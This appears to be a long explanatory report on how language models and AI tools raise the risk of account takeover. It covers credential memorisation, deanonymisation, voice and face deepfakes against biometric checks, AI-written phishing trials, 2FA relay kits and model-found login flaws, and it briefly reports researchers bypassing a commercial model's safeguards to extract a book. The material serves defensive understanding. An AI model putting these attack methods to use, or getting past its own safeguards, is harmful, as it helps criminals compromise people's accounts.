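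Truffle Security has a commercial interest in the problem, but it checked each credential with the service that issued it, so its counts are fairly convincing. They are weaker evidence of harm, because many of the exposed databases seem to be tutorials and side projects, and the median MongoDB database held only 2.8 megabytes. But one credential gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal data, which the company estimates covers about 3.7 per cent of the world's population. Finding a credential in a dataset also doesn't prove that any model has memorised it.

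### From a memorised string to an open account

To use a memorised password, an attacker must extract it, link it to an account and find that it still works. The probability of success is

P(extracted) × P(linked, if extracted) × P(valid, if extracted and linked).

Noor and colleagues' Llama model reproduced about 16 per cent of the values that appeared five times. If an attacker extracted passwords from a tuned model at that rate, linked half of them to accounts, and found that half of the linked ones still worked, 4 per cent of the model's passwords would be usable. Both one-half figures are assumptions, and none of these studies followed a secret from training text to an account break-in.

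Linking a memorised detail to a person can be hard. Szep and colleagues gave a tuned model with one billion weights the text that came before a name in a hospital record. Its most likely answers included the right name once. They found 1,604 matches when they counted any name that appeared anywhere in the records, but the model had produced 1,940 such matches before tuning, so most were probably common names. Noor and colleagues avoided this difficulty by assuming that the attacker already knew the text just before the secret, but an attacker who knows that much about a private record may also know whose it is.

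An attacker with an API key doesn't need to know which account it belongs to, because the service can look up the account from the key. But the attacker still has to separate real keys from invented ones. In Zhao and colleagues' tests with lightly altered prompts, about 24 per cent of the plausible candidates for Google keys were real, but only about 2 per cent of those for OpenAI keys were.

An exposed key is worthless once its owner revokes it, but owners often leave it working. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cites research by Meli and colleagues, who found that many keys in public code stayed valid long after publication. An old password still has some value because it helps an attacker guess the new one.

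The credentials that Ayrey describes are mostly keys, tokens and database logins, so memorisation is a more immediate danger to developers' and companies' accounts than to personal email. Someone who already controls a mailbox can search it for passwords, which is easier than extracting them from a model. A personal account is most at risk when a company tunes a model on private conversations or documents that contain passwords and then lets outsiders use the model.

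### Cleaning the training text

A developer can scan the text before training and remove anything that looks like a secret. Ayrey calls this the cheapest step in the pipeline. Scanning works best for keys with a fixed format and worst for passwords such as nora1987, which look like ordinary usernames. Stricter rules catch more secrets but delete more harmless text.

Carlini and colleagues tried to find secrets without relying on their format. They trained two models on separate parts of the data and removed sentences to which the models gave very different probabilities. The method missed some secrets, and it can fail when the same secret appears in both parts. The researchers recommend filtering but do not consider it an effective defence by itself.

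Removing duplicates from the training data reduces the repetition that drives memorisation. Noor and colleagues cite earlier work in which models regenerated duplicated passages far more often than other passages. The main drawback is the computing needed to compare documents across a very large collection.

But deduplication that compares whole documents misses a key that appears on thousands of different pages, as Common Crawl's most repeated key did. Ayrey notes that deduplicated and filtered versions of public datasets still contain the same live credentials. Even perfect deduplication leaves one copy, and Carlini's small network memorised a single copy after repeated training passes.

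### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, A a training procedure that includes some randomness, and S any set of possible results. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Epsilon (ε) limits how much more likely a result can become because one record was present, and a smaller value gives stronger protection. Delta (δ) is a small extra probability allowed on top of that limit. Suppose a woman's six-digit PIN appears in one record. A model trained without that record might have a one-in-a-million chance of producing the PIN in a single attempt. The table shows the highest probability the definition permits if the record was included and δ is 1 in 100,000.

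| ε | e^ε | Highest permitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | About 1 in 79,000 |
| 5 | 148 | About 1 in 6,300 |
| 8 | 2,981 | About 1 in 330 |

Developers usually achieve this by calculating the change that each example would make to the weights, capping its size, and adding random noise before applying the combined change. Capping alone is not reliable. In Noor and colleagues' tests, it delayed extraction for two models, but for Gemma-3-1B it raised the extraction rate at 50 appearances from 61.7 to 83.3 per cent.

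Noor and colleagues extracted nothing in 9,600 attempts with noise added and ε set to 5, even for values that appeared 50 times. The formal guarantee does not explain this result, because it covers only one record. For a secret in 50 records, the effective ε is 250, at which the guarantee rules out almost nothing. Carlini and colleagues also found exposures of only about 3 bits when ε was a billion. Noise seems to protect secrets much better in practice than the formal guarantee implies, but this extra protection has been shown only against the attacks researchers have tried.

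The model can lose a lot of accuracy. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Noor's Llama model fell from 78.8 to 47.4 per cent and Gemma-2-2B from 86.5 to 73.8. VaultGemma-1B fell to 32.4 per cent, about the same as guessing randomly among three answers. Training also took Carlini and colleagues 10 to 100 times as long, although they were using 2018 software.

### Unlearning and output filters

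Unlearning makes a trained model less likely to produce chosen strings, without retraining it from scratch. Szep and colleagues tested a method that trains the model further to give those strings lower probabilities. They also tried preference training, which teaches the model to favour versions of a text with the personal details masked.

Both methods generally balanced privacy and performance more consistently than differential privacy did, and cost less to run. They also protected privacy better when an attacker sampled many answers for each record. Differential privacy did best on one measure, reducing matches with any name in the hospital's discharge reports by more than 60 per cent, but its results varied considerably between training runs.

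Unlearning has the same weakness as filtering, because the developer must first find examples of what the model should forget. Szep and colleagues found that the results depended on the quality and number of those examples. Unlearning also doesn't change copies of the model that other people have already downloaded.

An output filter checks a model's answer before the user sees it and can block strings that look like keys or match known training text. It leaves the weights unchanged, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who has a copy of the model. It can also block legitimate answers, such as example code containing a dummy key.

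The closest evidence on how well such safeguards work comes from attempts to extract books. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of four commercial models in 2025. The researchers extracted 76.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter book from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 without bypassing any safeguards. After bypassing Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards, they extracted 95.8 per cent. GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter, and most of their experiments with other books yielded 10 per cent or less. A famous book appears in training data far more often than a typical password, so these rates do not apply to secrets. They do show that commercial safeguards can fail to stop a model from reproducing text it has memorised.

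### Not collecting the data

A model cannot memorise records it was never trained on, so a company can leave customer conversations out of tuning, delete them after a short time, or let the model look up records when needed instead of training on them. The model may then learn less, and anyone who controls the assistant can still reach the records it can look up.

One company's restraint does little to protect personal details in text that is already public. *Position* (2025) argues that privacy involves more than memorisation, and that people whose details appear in public text never agreed to its use for AI training. They usually cannot withdraw copies of that text either.

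Ayrey recommends revoking any key that has appeared in public code, on a web page or in a chatbot conversation. The copies in datasets and models then stop working. The owner has to create a new key and update every program that used the old one, and many owners don't act even after a warning. People can also change their passwords, preferably to something unrelated to the old one. But they can't change their birth date, past addresses or mother's maiden name, which may still help someone impersonate them years later.

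## Impersonating the account holder or deceiving them

Websites have long accepted facts such as a birth date or a mother's maiden name as proof of identity. An attacker who has collected these facts, from a model or elsewhere, can try to impersonate the account holder to a website or help desk. The attacker can also use them to write a convincing message that tricks the account holder into handing over their credentials.

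### Security questions

A security question asks for a fact that the account holder supplied earlier, such as the name of her first teacher. *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* (Bonneau, Caron and colleagues, 2015) studied how these questions worked at Google, using data from millions of account recovery attempts.

An attacker who knows nothing about a person can try the most common answers to security questions. According to Google (2015), the single guess "pizza" would match the favourite food of 19.7 per cent of English-speaking users. Ten guesses would match the birth city of 39 per cent of Korean-speaking users and the father's middle name of 21 per cent of Spanish-speaking users. By comparison, KNNGuess needed an old password and 100 guesses to find 25.4 per cent of common users' changed passwords.

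False answers to security questions made guessing easier overall, because people invent answers in predictable ways. Of the users who admitted to giving false answers, 37 per cent said they wanted to make them harder to guess. About 40 per cent of English-speaking users in the US could not recall their answers when they needed them, whereas reset codes sent by text message worked more than 80 per cent of the time. Help Net Security's *Account recovery via secret questions is a bad idea* reports that the success rate for the favourite-food question fell from 74 per cent after a month to 47 per cent after a year. Bonneau and colleagues concluded that it is next to impossible to find questions that are both secure and memorable, and that sites should never rely on them alone.

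An attacker who has personal information about the account holder can guess the answers to security questions much better than one who tries common answers such as "pizza". In 2008, an intruder got into the Yahoo account of Sarah Palin, then a candidate for US vice-president, by answering her security questions. These included her date of birth and where she met her husband, according to slides by Bonneau and colleagues. Anyone could look up such facts about a politician. Less prominent people had some protection, because few strangers would spend an afternoon reading their old posts.

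A language model can now often identify people from their online posts. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each person's posts, removed names, handles and links, and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and declined to name almost all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

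The researchers also built a version for large databases. One model extracts facts about a person from their posts, and a search over numerical summaries finds the most similar candidates. Another model compares the best candidates with the posts, and the program names someone only if the match reaches a minimum confidence score. With that minimum set so that 99 per cent of the named matches were right, the search alone identified 4.4 per cent of Hacker News users. Adding the comparison raised this to 45.1 per cent, while an older method without language models identified 0.1 per cent.

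Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these users were easier to identify than most people who post under a pseudonym, because they had published their own identities. When the researchers tried to match Reddit users across film communities, the method matched only 2.8 per cent at the same precision. They did not try to answer anyone's security questions, but an attacker who wanted to do so would likewise need to extract details such as a home town from casual posts and connect them to a real person, whose account he could then look for.

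### Voice, face and typing

Some services compare the person with a stored sample instead of asking a question. The verifier gives each new sample a score and accepts it if the score reaches a threshold. Its mistakes are of two kinds:

false acceptance rate = impostor attempts accepted ÷ all impostor attempts

false rejection rate = genuine attempts rejected ÷ all genuine attempts

A stricter threshold lowers the false acceptance rate and raises the false rejection rate. Researchers often report the equal error rate, which is the value at which the two rates are equal. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) explains why this figure can mislead. A company willing to turn away only 1 per cent of its customers may need a laxer threshold, at which a system with a low equal error rate can still accept many impostors.

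A voice verifier uses a neural network to turn a recording into a vector that depends mainly on who is speaking. If **a** is the vector from enrolment and **b** the vector from the new recording, the score is their cosine similarity,

s = (**a** · **b**) ÷ (|**a**| × |**b**|),

which equals 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. A voice-cloning program learns from recordings of the victim to produce new speech whose vector lies close to hers.

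Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three free programs, using 20 minutes of speech from each person. They tested the clones on a voice-verification system set to accept only one ordinary impostor in 10,000. The clones passed 43.1, 56.2 or 82.7 per cent of the time, depending on the program. The clones' average scores were between 0.56 and 0.68, while two real recordings of the same person typically score 0.6 to 0.8.

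The paper's abstract refers to commercial verification systems, but the researchers trained their own verifier on a public dataset, so a bank's system could do better or worse. The test also doesn't show that a few seconds of a voicemail greeting would be enough.

A service can add a second model to detect synthetic speech. The best detector in the same study had an equal error rate of 0.83 per cent on speech from the programs it was trained on, but 24.84 per cent on speech from eight other programs. The second test used only 326 recordings, but it is more relevant because an attacker can choose a program that the detector wasn't trained on. These results support NIST's decision to forbid voice comparison at login.

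Face verifiers also compare vectors. To fool one, an attacker can run a face-swap program that replaces his face with the victim's in every video frame. He sends the result to the website through a virtual camera, which is software that the computer treats as a webcam. A single public photo of the victim can be enough for the face swap.

A liveness check tests whether a real person is in front of the camera. Many checks ask the user to turn her head, smile or cover an eye, in random order. This prevents an attacker from using a recording, but a live face swap copies his movements, so he can follow every instruction. The gestures are useful mainly because unusual poses cause errors in the swapped face, which a detector can find.

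*Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 108 live sessions, 72 of them attacks. The system accepted two of the 72 attacks (2.8 per cent) and rejected 11.1 per cent of the genuine users. The gestures improved detection. The detector gave a random attack a higher score than a random genuine session 87.8 per cent of the time while people sat still, and 98.8 per cent of the time during the gestures.

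But gestures that covered part of the face made attacks with one of the two swap programs harder to detect, possibly because that program has a setting that keeps hands visible in front of the swapped face. The researchers did not run the program without the setting, so they could not confirm the cause. Attackers also took longer to complete a gesture, because the swap programs need time to draw each frame. The median time was 3.6 or 4.0 seconds, depending on the program, compared with 3.1 seconds in genuine sessions.

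Only six people took part, and with two successes in 72 attempts, the true success rate could be nearly 10 per cent. A company that rejected one genuine customer in nine would also have to give many people another way to prove who they are, and the attacker could try that instead.

Other liveness checks use a phone's motion sensors to detect the tiny movements of a living hand. *A-Live* (2026) reports that its check wrongly accepted nine of 61,000 spoofing attempts on Android devices and none of 40,000 on Apple's iOS, and rejected fewer than 0.5 per cent of genuine users. The Android attempts ran on device farms, which are banks of phones under remote control. An attacker holding the phone presumably makes the same movements as a genuine user, so these rates may not apply to him.

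Typing checks measure how long a person holds each key and how much time passes between keys. Mouse checks measure the speed and path of the pointer. Typing is a weak way to identify anyone. The charts in *A Review of Several Keystroke Dynamics Methods* (2025) show equal error rates of 10.2 to 21.4 per cent on four datasets for a simple statistical method, although the accompanying text gives a rate of around 35 per cent. Even 10.2 per cent is about a thousand times the false match rate that NIST permits for biometrics.

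People's typing also changes over time. In *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics* (2026), the equal error rates of four methods rose by 58 to 75 per cent when people were tested seven weeks after enrolment instead of in the same week. A site can loosen its threshold to allow for this, but that makes it easier for impostors to pass.

A program can imitate typing by generating key timings that follow the patterns in recorded typing. *QUACK! Making the (Rubber) Ducky Talk* (2026) cites earlier work in which even simple imitation substantially raised false acceptance rates. In *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* (2026), timings from a neural network passed a check on all 11 datasets tested, but that check was designed to tell whether a person had composed a text or copied it from an AI system, not to identify the typist. The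 paper gives a success rate of about 60 per cent for earlier attacks on identity checks. To copy one person's rhythm, an attacker would need recordings of that person's key timings, which emails and messages don't contain.

### Help desks

An attacker who can't get past the automated checks can call someone who can override them. Help-desk staff can often reset a password and register a new phone for the second factor, so a single call may defeat both checks.

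In August 2023, an intruder called the help desk that the outsourcing company Cognizant ran for Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products. According to Clorox's complaint, filed in a California court in July 2025, the caller said he could not log in, and the staff gave him a new password and reset the second factor without checking who he was. Clorox put its losses from the resulting attack at about $380 million. Cognizant disputed the claim, saying Clorox had hired it only for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it had performed properly.

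The complaint describes an ordinary phone call, so it is evidence about weak procedures, not AI. A caller with a cloned voice and a detailed profile would have an advantage mainly at help desks that do check callers' identities, for instance by asking for a manager's name or putting the call through to a colleague who knows the employee. Live imitation has already worked in another setting. Firc and colleagues cite a widely reported case in which a finance worker paid out $25 million after a video call with a fake version of the company's finance chief.

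### Trials of AI-written phishing

An attacker who deceives the account holder doesn't have to pass these checks, because she passes them herself. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one recipient, for example by mentioning her current project and appearing to come from somebody in her field. It used to take an attacker a lot of research and writing for each target, but a language model can do both.

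*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) describes the largest trial that compared tailored with generic phishing emails. Each of the 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, was sent one simulated phishing email. For the AI-tailored emails, a program searched the web for the employee's address, summarised up to five pages into a profile, chose a plausible sender and wrote the message. A senior researcher tailored another 100 emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each. The remaining employees got one of two generic emails.

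| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Tailored by a researcher | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The paper reports a click rate of 10.0 per cent for the AI-tailored emails because it divides their clicks by the number of emails sent, whereas the table uses the number delivered throughout.

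These totals exaggerate the effect of tailoring. Only employees with some public information online could get a tailored email, while most generic emails went to employees with none, and the two groups may differ in how readily they click. The researchers also sent generic emails to some employees with public information, which allows a fairer comparison. Among employees with little information online, the click rate was 12.7 per cent for AI-tailored emails and 7.6 per cent for generic AI-written ones. The rates were 12.1 and 7.2 per cent for those with a medium amount, and 6.3 and 5.6 per cent for those with a large amount. Each generic rate comes from only about 100 people, but together the results suggest that tailoring increased clicks by a factor closer to 1.5 than to 3.

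Surprisingly, tailoring worked worst on the people with the most information online. Czybik and colleagues found that the models lost specific details when they paraphrased long profiles, which made the emails vaguer. People with a larger public presence may also be more cautious.

The university had warned all employees beforehand about a phishing exercise, which probably reduced clicks. It had also exempted the sender from its spam filter, but this may have made little difference, because the university's security systems flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested them.

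In a smaller trial, phishing emails written by AI worked as well as one written by human experts. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 101 people, recruited mostly around universities and divided into four groups. The share who clicked was 12 per cent for ordinary spam, 54 per cent for the experts' email, 54 per cent for fully automated AI emails, and 56 per cent for AI emails that a person had checked.

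The tie with the experts is weaker evidence of the AI's skill than it seems. The experts wrote one email about a research project that would interest people in many fields, while the AI tailored each message to its recipient. A formatting error also changed the link in 11 of the 24 expert emails, and those had an unusually high click rate of 72 per cent. With about 25 people in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the automated emails' click rate is roughly 35 to 71 per cent. The participants had also signed up to receive "targeted marketing emails" and told the researchers their field of work, so they had more reason to click than the employees in Braunschweig.

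Neither trial used a model that is strong by today's standards. Czybik and colleagues ran small open models on their own hardware, and Heiding and colleagues sent emails written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Current models may therefore get closer to the 24.2 per cent that a skilled person achieved in Braunschweig.

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 180 US workers about AI-written phishing emails with four levels of detail, from the name of the workplace up to a colleague and a shared project. With each added level, the odds that a person said they would click rose by 28 per cent. If 20 per cent of people said they would click at the lowest level, about 34 per cent would say so at the highest. But wrong or vague details made people suspicious, as did requests through an unusual channel. The participants knew all the emails were fake, so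 their answers can't predict real clicks.

### From a click to an open account

A click is not an account takeover. The links in both trials led to harmless pages, and neither trial measured how many people would have typed in a password. For a takeover, the person must go on to give up a credential, and the attacker must be able to log in with it:

P(takeover) = P(click) × P(gives credential, if clicked) × P(login works, if credential given).

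Suppose that 10 per cent of recipients click, 30 per cent of those enter their password, and half of the resulting logins succeed. The attacker then gets into 1.5 per cent of the accounts.

A second factor should make a stolen password very unlikely to give an attacker access to the account, but a relay page can get around it. The link takes the victim to a page that looks like her provider's login page and passes everything she enters, including the one-time code, to the real site. The site then returns a session token, which the relay keeps. The attacker can use the account until the session ends or somebody revokes the token. A passkey would prevent this attack because it would not work on the relay page.

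Help Net Security's *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in* summarises a report by the security company Elastic, which found that criminals were still using Tycoon 2FA, a ready-made relay kit. Elastic also found a variant that needs no fake login page. The attacker starts a login on his own device and persuades the victim to enter a short code on Microsoft's real sign-in page, which approves the attacker's session. Neither technique requires a language model, but using one makes both more dangerous by giving more people a believable reason to log in.

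### Does tailoring pay?

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that criminals have had to choose between attacking many people with a generic method and attacking a few valuable targets with a tailored one. They use a simple model of an attack's value:

value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost.

In their paper, the cost is that of finding a software flaw and building an attack on it, which the attacker pays once. Tailored phishing has a further cost for every person he writes to, including those who never respond. Let N be the number of targets, s the share of them who become victims, m the profit per victim, c the cost of tailoring one message and F the fixed cost. Then

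value = N × (s × m − c) − F.

In a hypothetical campaign with 10,000 targets, a 2 per cent success rate and $500 from each victim, the attacker takes $100,000 from 200 victims. If we ignore the fixed cost for now, tailoring the messages by hand at $20 each costs $200,000, so he loses $100,000. If a model tailors them for $0.10 each, he spends $1,000 and gains $99,000.

The assumed cost of $0.10 is, if anything, too high. Czybik and colleagues spent about $0.03 per email, and Heiding and colleagues spent about $0.04. When Heiding's team researched and wrote emails by hand, each one took 34 minutes.

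The success rate is much less certain. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how often a click on a phishing link leads to money, so they used figures from online marketing, where between 0.6 and 7.9 per cent of clicks lead to a sale, with a median of 2.35 per cent. If 10 per cent of targets click and 2.35 per cent of those clicks lead to money, the success rate is 0.235 per cent, about a ninth of the 2 per cent in the example. To reach 2 per cent with the same number of clicks, one click in five would have to lead to money.

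The example also leaves out the cost of getting money out of an opened account. Someone has to search the account, get past the bank's checks, move the funds and pay launderers. Heiding and colleagues also omit this cost, and say their profit estimates are probably too high as a result. The table shows what happens to the model-written campaign if cashing out costs an assumed $450 per victim, and if the attacker must also build the phishing system, which Heiding and colleagues estimate at $16,120.

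| Assumptions | Expected victims | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 200 | Gain of $99,000 |
| Success rate of 0.235% | 23.5 | Gain of $10,750 |
| Cashing out costs $450 per victim | 200 | Gain of $9,000 |
| Both changes | 23.5 | Gain of $175 |
| Both changes, plus building the system | 23.5 | Loss of $15,945 |

Under the last set of assumptions, the attacker would need more than 900,000 targets to recover the cost of the system, so writing messages cheaply doesn't guarantee a profit. Once a message costs a few cents, profit depends almost entirely on how many people fall for it and how much money the attacker keeps after cashing out.

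The comparison with manual work also changes if people write better emails than the model does. In Braunschweig, the researcher's emails got 2.3 times as many clicks as the AI's. If the same ratio applied to the 2 per cent success rate in the original example, emails tailored by hand would succeed about 4.7 per cent of the time and earn roughly $33,000 instead of losing $100,000. Using the model would still earn three times as much, and the criminal would not have to find people to write 10,000 emails.

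Carlini and colleagues argue that a model's mistakes matter little to such an attacker, since a 10 per cent failure rate loses him only 10 per cent of the value. This holds if failures do him no other harm, but in phishing they may, because one suspicious employee can report the message and the company can then block the sender for everyone. The researchers also expect models to reduce the cost of profiting from each victim by finding whatever is most valuable in the victim's files, an idea they tested on the Enron emails.

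The cost model can also be used to estimate which victims are worth attacking. At a 2 per cent success rate, tailoring messages by hand pays only if the average victim yields more than $1,000 after the costs of cashing out. If an AI model writes the messages for $0.10 each, the threshold falls to $5. Many ordinary email accounts are probably worth between $5 and $1,000 to a thief, so their owners can no longer assume they are too unimportant to be targeted personally.

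## Finding flaws in login and account software

Guessing, extraction and impersonation all depend on information about the account holder. A flaw in the login software can let an attacker in without that information and may expose every account on the site at once. Language models can now find such flaws, including a kind that automated tools have usually missed.

### Why nothing crashes

Many serious software flaws are memory faults, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory reserved for it. Researchers often find them by fuzzing, which means feeding a program random input until it fails. A checking tool can stop the program at the first illegal memory access, so the tester doesn't need to know what the program is for.

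A logic flaw is different, because the code runs as written but permits what its rules should forbid. Take an invented library website that asks for a password and a texted code, but lets members skip the code on a device they have used before. With X for access, P for the password and S for the code as before, and D for the site's own record that it knows the device, the intended rule is

X ⇐ P ∧ (S ∨ D),

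where ∨ means "or". But the programmer left it to the browser to report whether the device is known, and the server trusts the report. The rule in force is therefore X ⇐ P ∧ (S ∨ C), where C is the browser's claim. Any visitor can make a browser send that claim, so the rule shrinks to X ⇐ P, and the second factor protects nobody.

A fuzzer might send the claim by chance and still miss the flaw, because the server would return an ordinary welcome page. To recognise the flaw, the tester must know that the server should have asked this visitor for a code.

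Rocket.Chat, an open-source messaging program, has had flaws of this type. *CVE-2026-28514* (2026), a record from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a component that accepted any password for any user who had a password. The code treated the pending result of the password check as a yes instead of waiting for the check to finish. vuln.today's *CVE-2026-30831* (2026) describes another flaw, in which one login method skipped the second factor and admitted deactivated users, although the standard login enforced both checks. The developers have fixed both flaws.

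Testers can write down the missing rule themselves. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) put a unique marker in data that a user must not be able to read and checked whether it appeared. It detected forbidden changes by inspecting the database, because judging by the site's response often gave the wrong answer. This works well, but someone has to write a test for each rule.

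### What a language model adds

A language model can compare what login code does with what it should do. The model has learned from other software that a login should admit only the account holder, and the names and comments in a program often show which checks the programmer intended. In the library website's code, a model could detect that one part requires a texted passcode and another part skips that check based only on what the visitor claims.

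Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how they search for software flaws at Anthropic. They put a program and its source code on an isolated system and have the model rate how likely each file is to contain interesting flaws. Files that handle logins can get the top rating. Copies of the model then take one file each, look for possible flaws in the code and run the program to test whether they are real. Another copy reviews the reports and filters out flaws that would affect almost nobody.

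For memory faults, the checking tool shows whether a report is true. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge they have no comparable test for logic flaws, so false reports are harder to rule out.

A model that doesn't follow the code far enough can raise a false alarm. In one example from *Sifting the Noise* (2026), a model warned that a visitor could control a database query. An AI agent working through the same code calculated that 7 × 18 + 106 is 232, which exceeds the program's limit of 200, so the dangerous branch could never run. But the agents also made mistakes, and often confirmed a different problem from the one they had to check. Login code can cause similar false alarms, because a check that seems to be missing may be in another file.

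According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), leading models excel at finding contradictions in two-factor logins but struggle with the complicated permission rules of large companies. For example, whether an accountant may approve an invoice can depend on her department, the amount and an agreement that nobody wrote into the code. The group also saw attackers experiment with giving a model a collection of over 85,000 real flaws, which can direct it towards logic flaws it might otherwise overlook.

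### Mythos Preview's login bypasses

On 7 April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected partners, had found many logic flaws in web applications. Several were complete authentication bypasses, which let a visitor who had not logged in become an administrator. Others let a visitor log in to an account without its password or two-factor code.

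Outsiders could check almost none of this at the time. Carlini and colleagues did not name the affected web applications because, they said, none of the flaws they had disclosed in this category had been patched yet. For several other findings, they published a cryptographic hash of the report. A hash lets anyone confirm later that the report existed by a certain date and that Anthropic has not changed it since, but it does not prove that the flaw is real. The passage on web applications included no hashes.

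Anthropic (2026) now maintains a public dashboard of flaws found by its models, including Mythos Preview. On 2 November, the dashboard listed about 95 public records in CVE, the standard catalogue of software flaws. Most were memory faults, and only three were labelled as authentication bypasses, one of which concerned deleting files. These records confirm only a small part of the April claim, but Anthropic withholds the details of each flaw until its disclosure period ends.

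The most serious of the three, in Rocket.Chat, had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. The dashboard describes it as a "complete authentication bypass to admin permissions". OSV's *CVE-2026-29198* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws, describes it more narrowly as an account takeover that is possible if the installation has a connection for outside applications. The cause was an injection flaw, in which a program treats a visitor's input as part of a database query, so this was not purely a logic flaw.

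Anthropic's *ANT-2026-ZQ8AY22X · craftcms/cms* (2026) describes a better example of a logic flaw. Craft CMS, a program for managing websites, accepted a token issued for one purpose as permission to log in as another user. Anthropic credits Mythos Preview with the discovery and dates the patch to 18 February, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-32267* (2026) dates the public advisory to 16 March. Both dates are earlier than the April statement by Carlini and colleagues that none of the disclosed flaws had a patch, so they either overlooked this one or did not count it.

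The Craft CMS case is also weak evidence that the model found the flaw first, because Anthropic published the hash of its report only on 8 May, after the advisory was public. The evidence is stronger for a flaw in the login service of Supabase, a company that provides databases and logins for other companies' and developers' apps. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-CT4ZXP4Z · supabase/auth* (2026) dates the hash to 17 May and the patch to 13 July, so the report existed eight weeks before the fix.

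The Supabase flaw could give an attacker a session that counted as having passed the second factor, but only if the attacker had a token stolen from the victim. Claude rated its severity as medium. Anthropic found both this flaw and the Craft CMS one by analysing code, and had not reproduced either in a running program when it wrote the reports. The developers' patches are therefore better evidence that the flaws were real than the reports are.

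### A criminal group's two-factor zero-day

A zero-day is a software flaw that its maker does not yet know about. On 11 May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group disclosed that criminals had prepared an attack exploiting a zero-day in a popular open-source, web-based tool for administering computer systems. It was the first zero-day attack that Google believed criminals had developed with AI.

The flaw let an attacker who had a valid username and password skip the second factor. Getting those credentials is a real obstacle, but the second factor exists to stop people who already have them. A developer had hard-coded an exception based on an assumption about what the program could trust, so the flaw resembles the one on the invented library website.

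Google has "high confidence" that an AI model helped find the flaw and build the attack. Its published reasons come from the attack script, which had textbook formatting, detailed help menus, many explanatory notes and an invented severity score. Severity scores normally come from someone who has assessed a reported flaw, so an invented score for an unreported flaw suggests that a language model was involved.

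These signs are much better evidence that a model wrote the script than that it found the flaw. A person could have found the exception and then asked a model to write the code. Google may have more evidence that it has not published. It argues that models are good at spotting such contradictions, which makes it plausible that a model found this flaw but does not show that one did.

Google believes the criminals planned to attack many targets at once, and that its discovery may have prevented this. It helped the developer fix the flaw. The invented score that Google describes in the script was a mistake, but it would not have stopped the attack from working. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Hackers used AI to build zero-day attack, Google researchers say*, Google did not name the criminals, the tool or the model, but said it did not think the criminals had used Mythos or its own Gemini.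 Outsiders therefore can't examine the flaw or test whether a model would find it.

Ryan Dewhurst of the security company watchTowr sees the case as part of an older trend. He says in The Hacker News' *Hackers Used AI to Develop First Known Zero-Day 2FA Bypass* (2026) that the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it has been shrinking for years.

### Testing agents on web applications

To measure how well an agent finds flaws, researchers need applications whose flaws they already know. They can then calculate

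recall = known flaws found ÷ all known flaws

precision = true reports ÷ all reports.

*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) describes five such web applications with a total of 118 known flaws. These include login bypasses and business logic errors, such as a banking application mishandling transfers of negative amounts. The banking application has only seven flaws, so finding one more raises recall by 14 percentage points, which makes results from a single small application unreliable.

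Invented applications may also be easier or harder than real ones. *Antiproof* (2026) instead uses 66 flaws from real projects, some of them authentication and access-control bypasses. But a model may have read about real flaws like these during training. Carlini and colleagues moved to searching for zero-days partly because a model can't remember a flaw that nobody has published.

In April, *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) described language models as relatively weak at attacking web applications, based on earlier studies and its own pilot experiments. That judgement may already be out of date. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) quoted XBOW, which sells automated security testing, calling Mythos Preview a "significant step up over all existing models" on XBOW's web benchmark. The quotation gives no success rate, and Anthropic chose which testers to quote.

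By November, outside security firms working for Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 findings on its dashboard, many more than any of these benchmarks contains. They confirmed 6,009 (94.2 per cent) as real, and the rest were false reports. The confirmed findings include some flaws that others had already reported and some that the developers won't fix. The share confirmed is probably lower for login flaws, because memory faults are easier to verify.

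The models also tend to rate too many flaws as critical. Of 302 findings that Claude rated as critical, the firms agreed on 170 (56 per cent) and downgraded most of the others to high.

None of these precision figures measures how many flaws the models missed. Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real program, so researchers can measure recall only on benchmarks.

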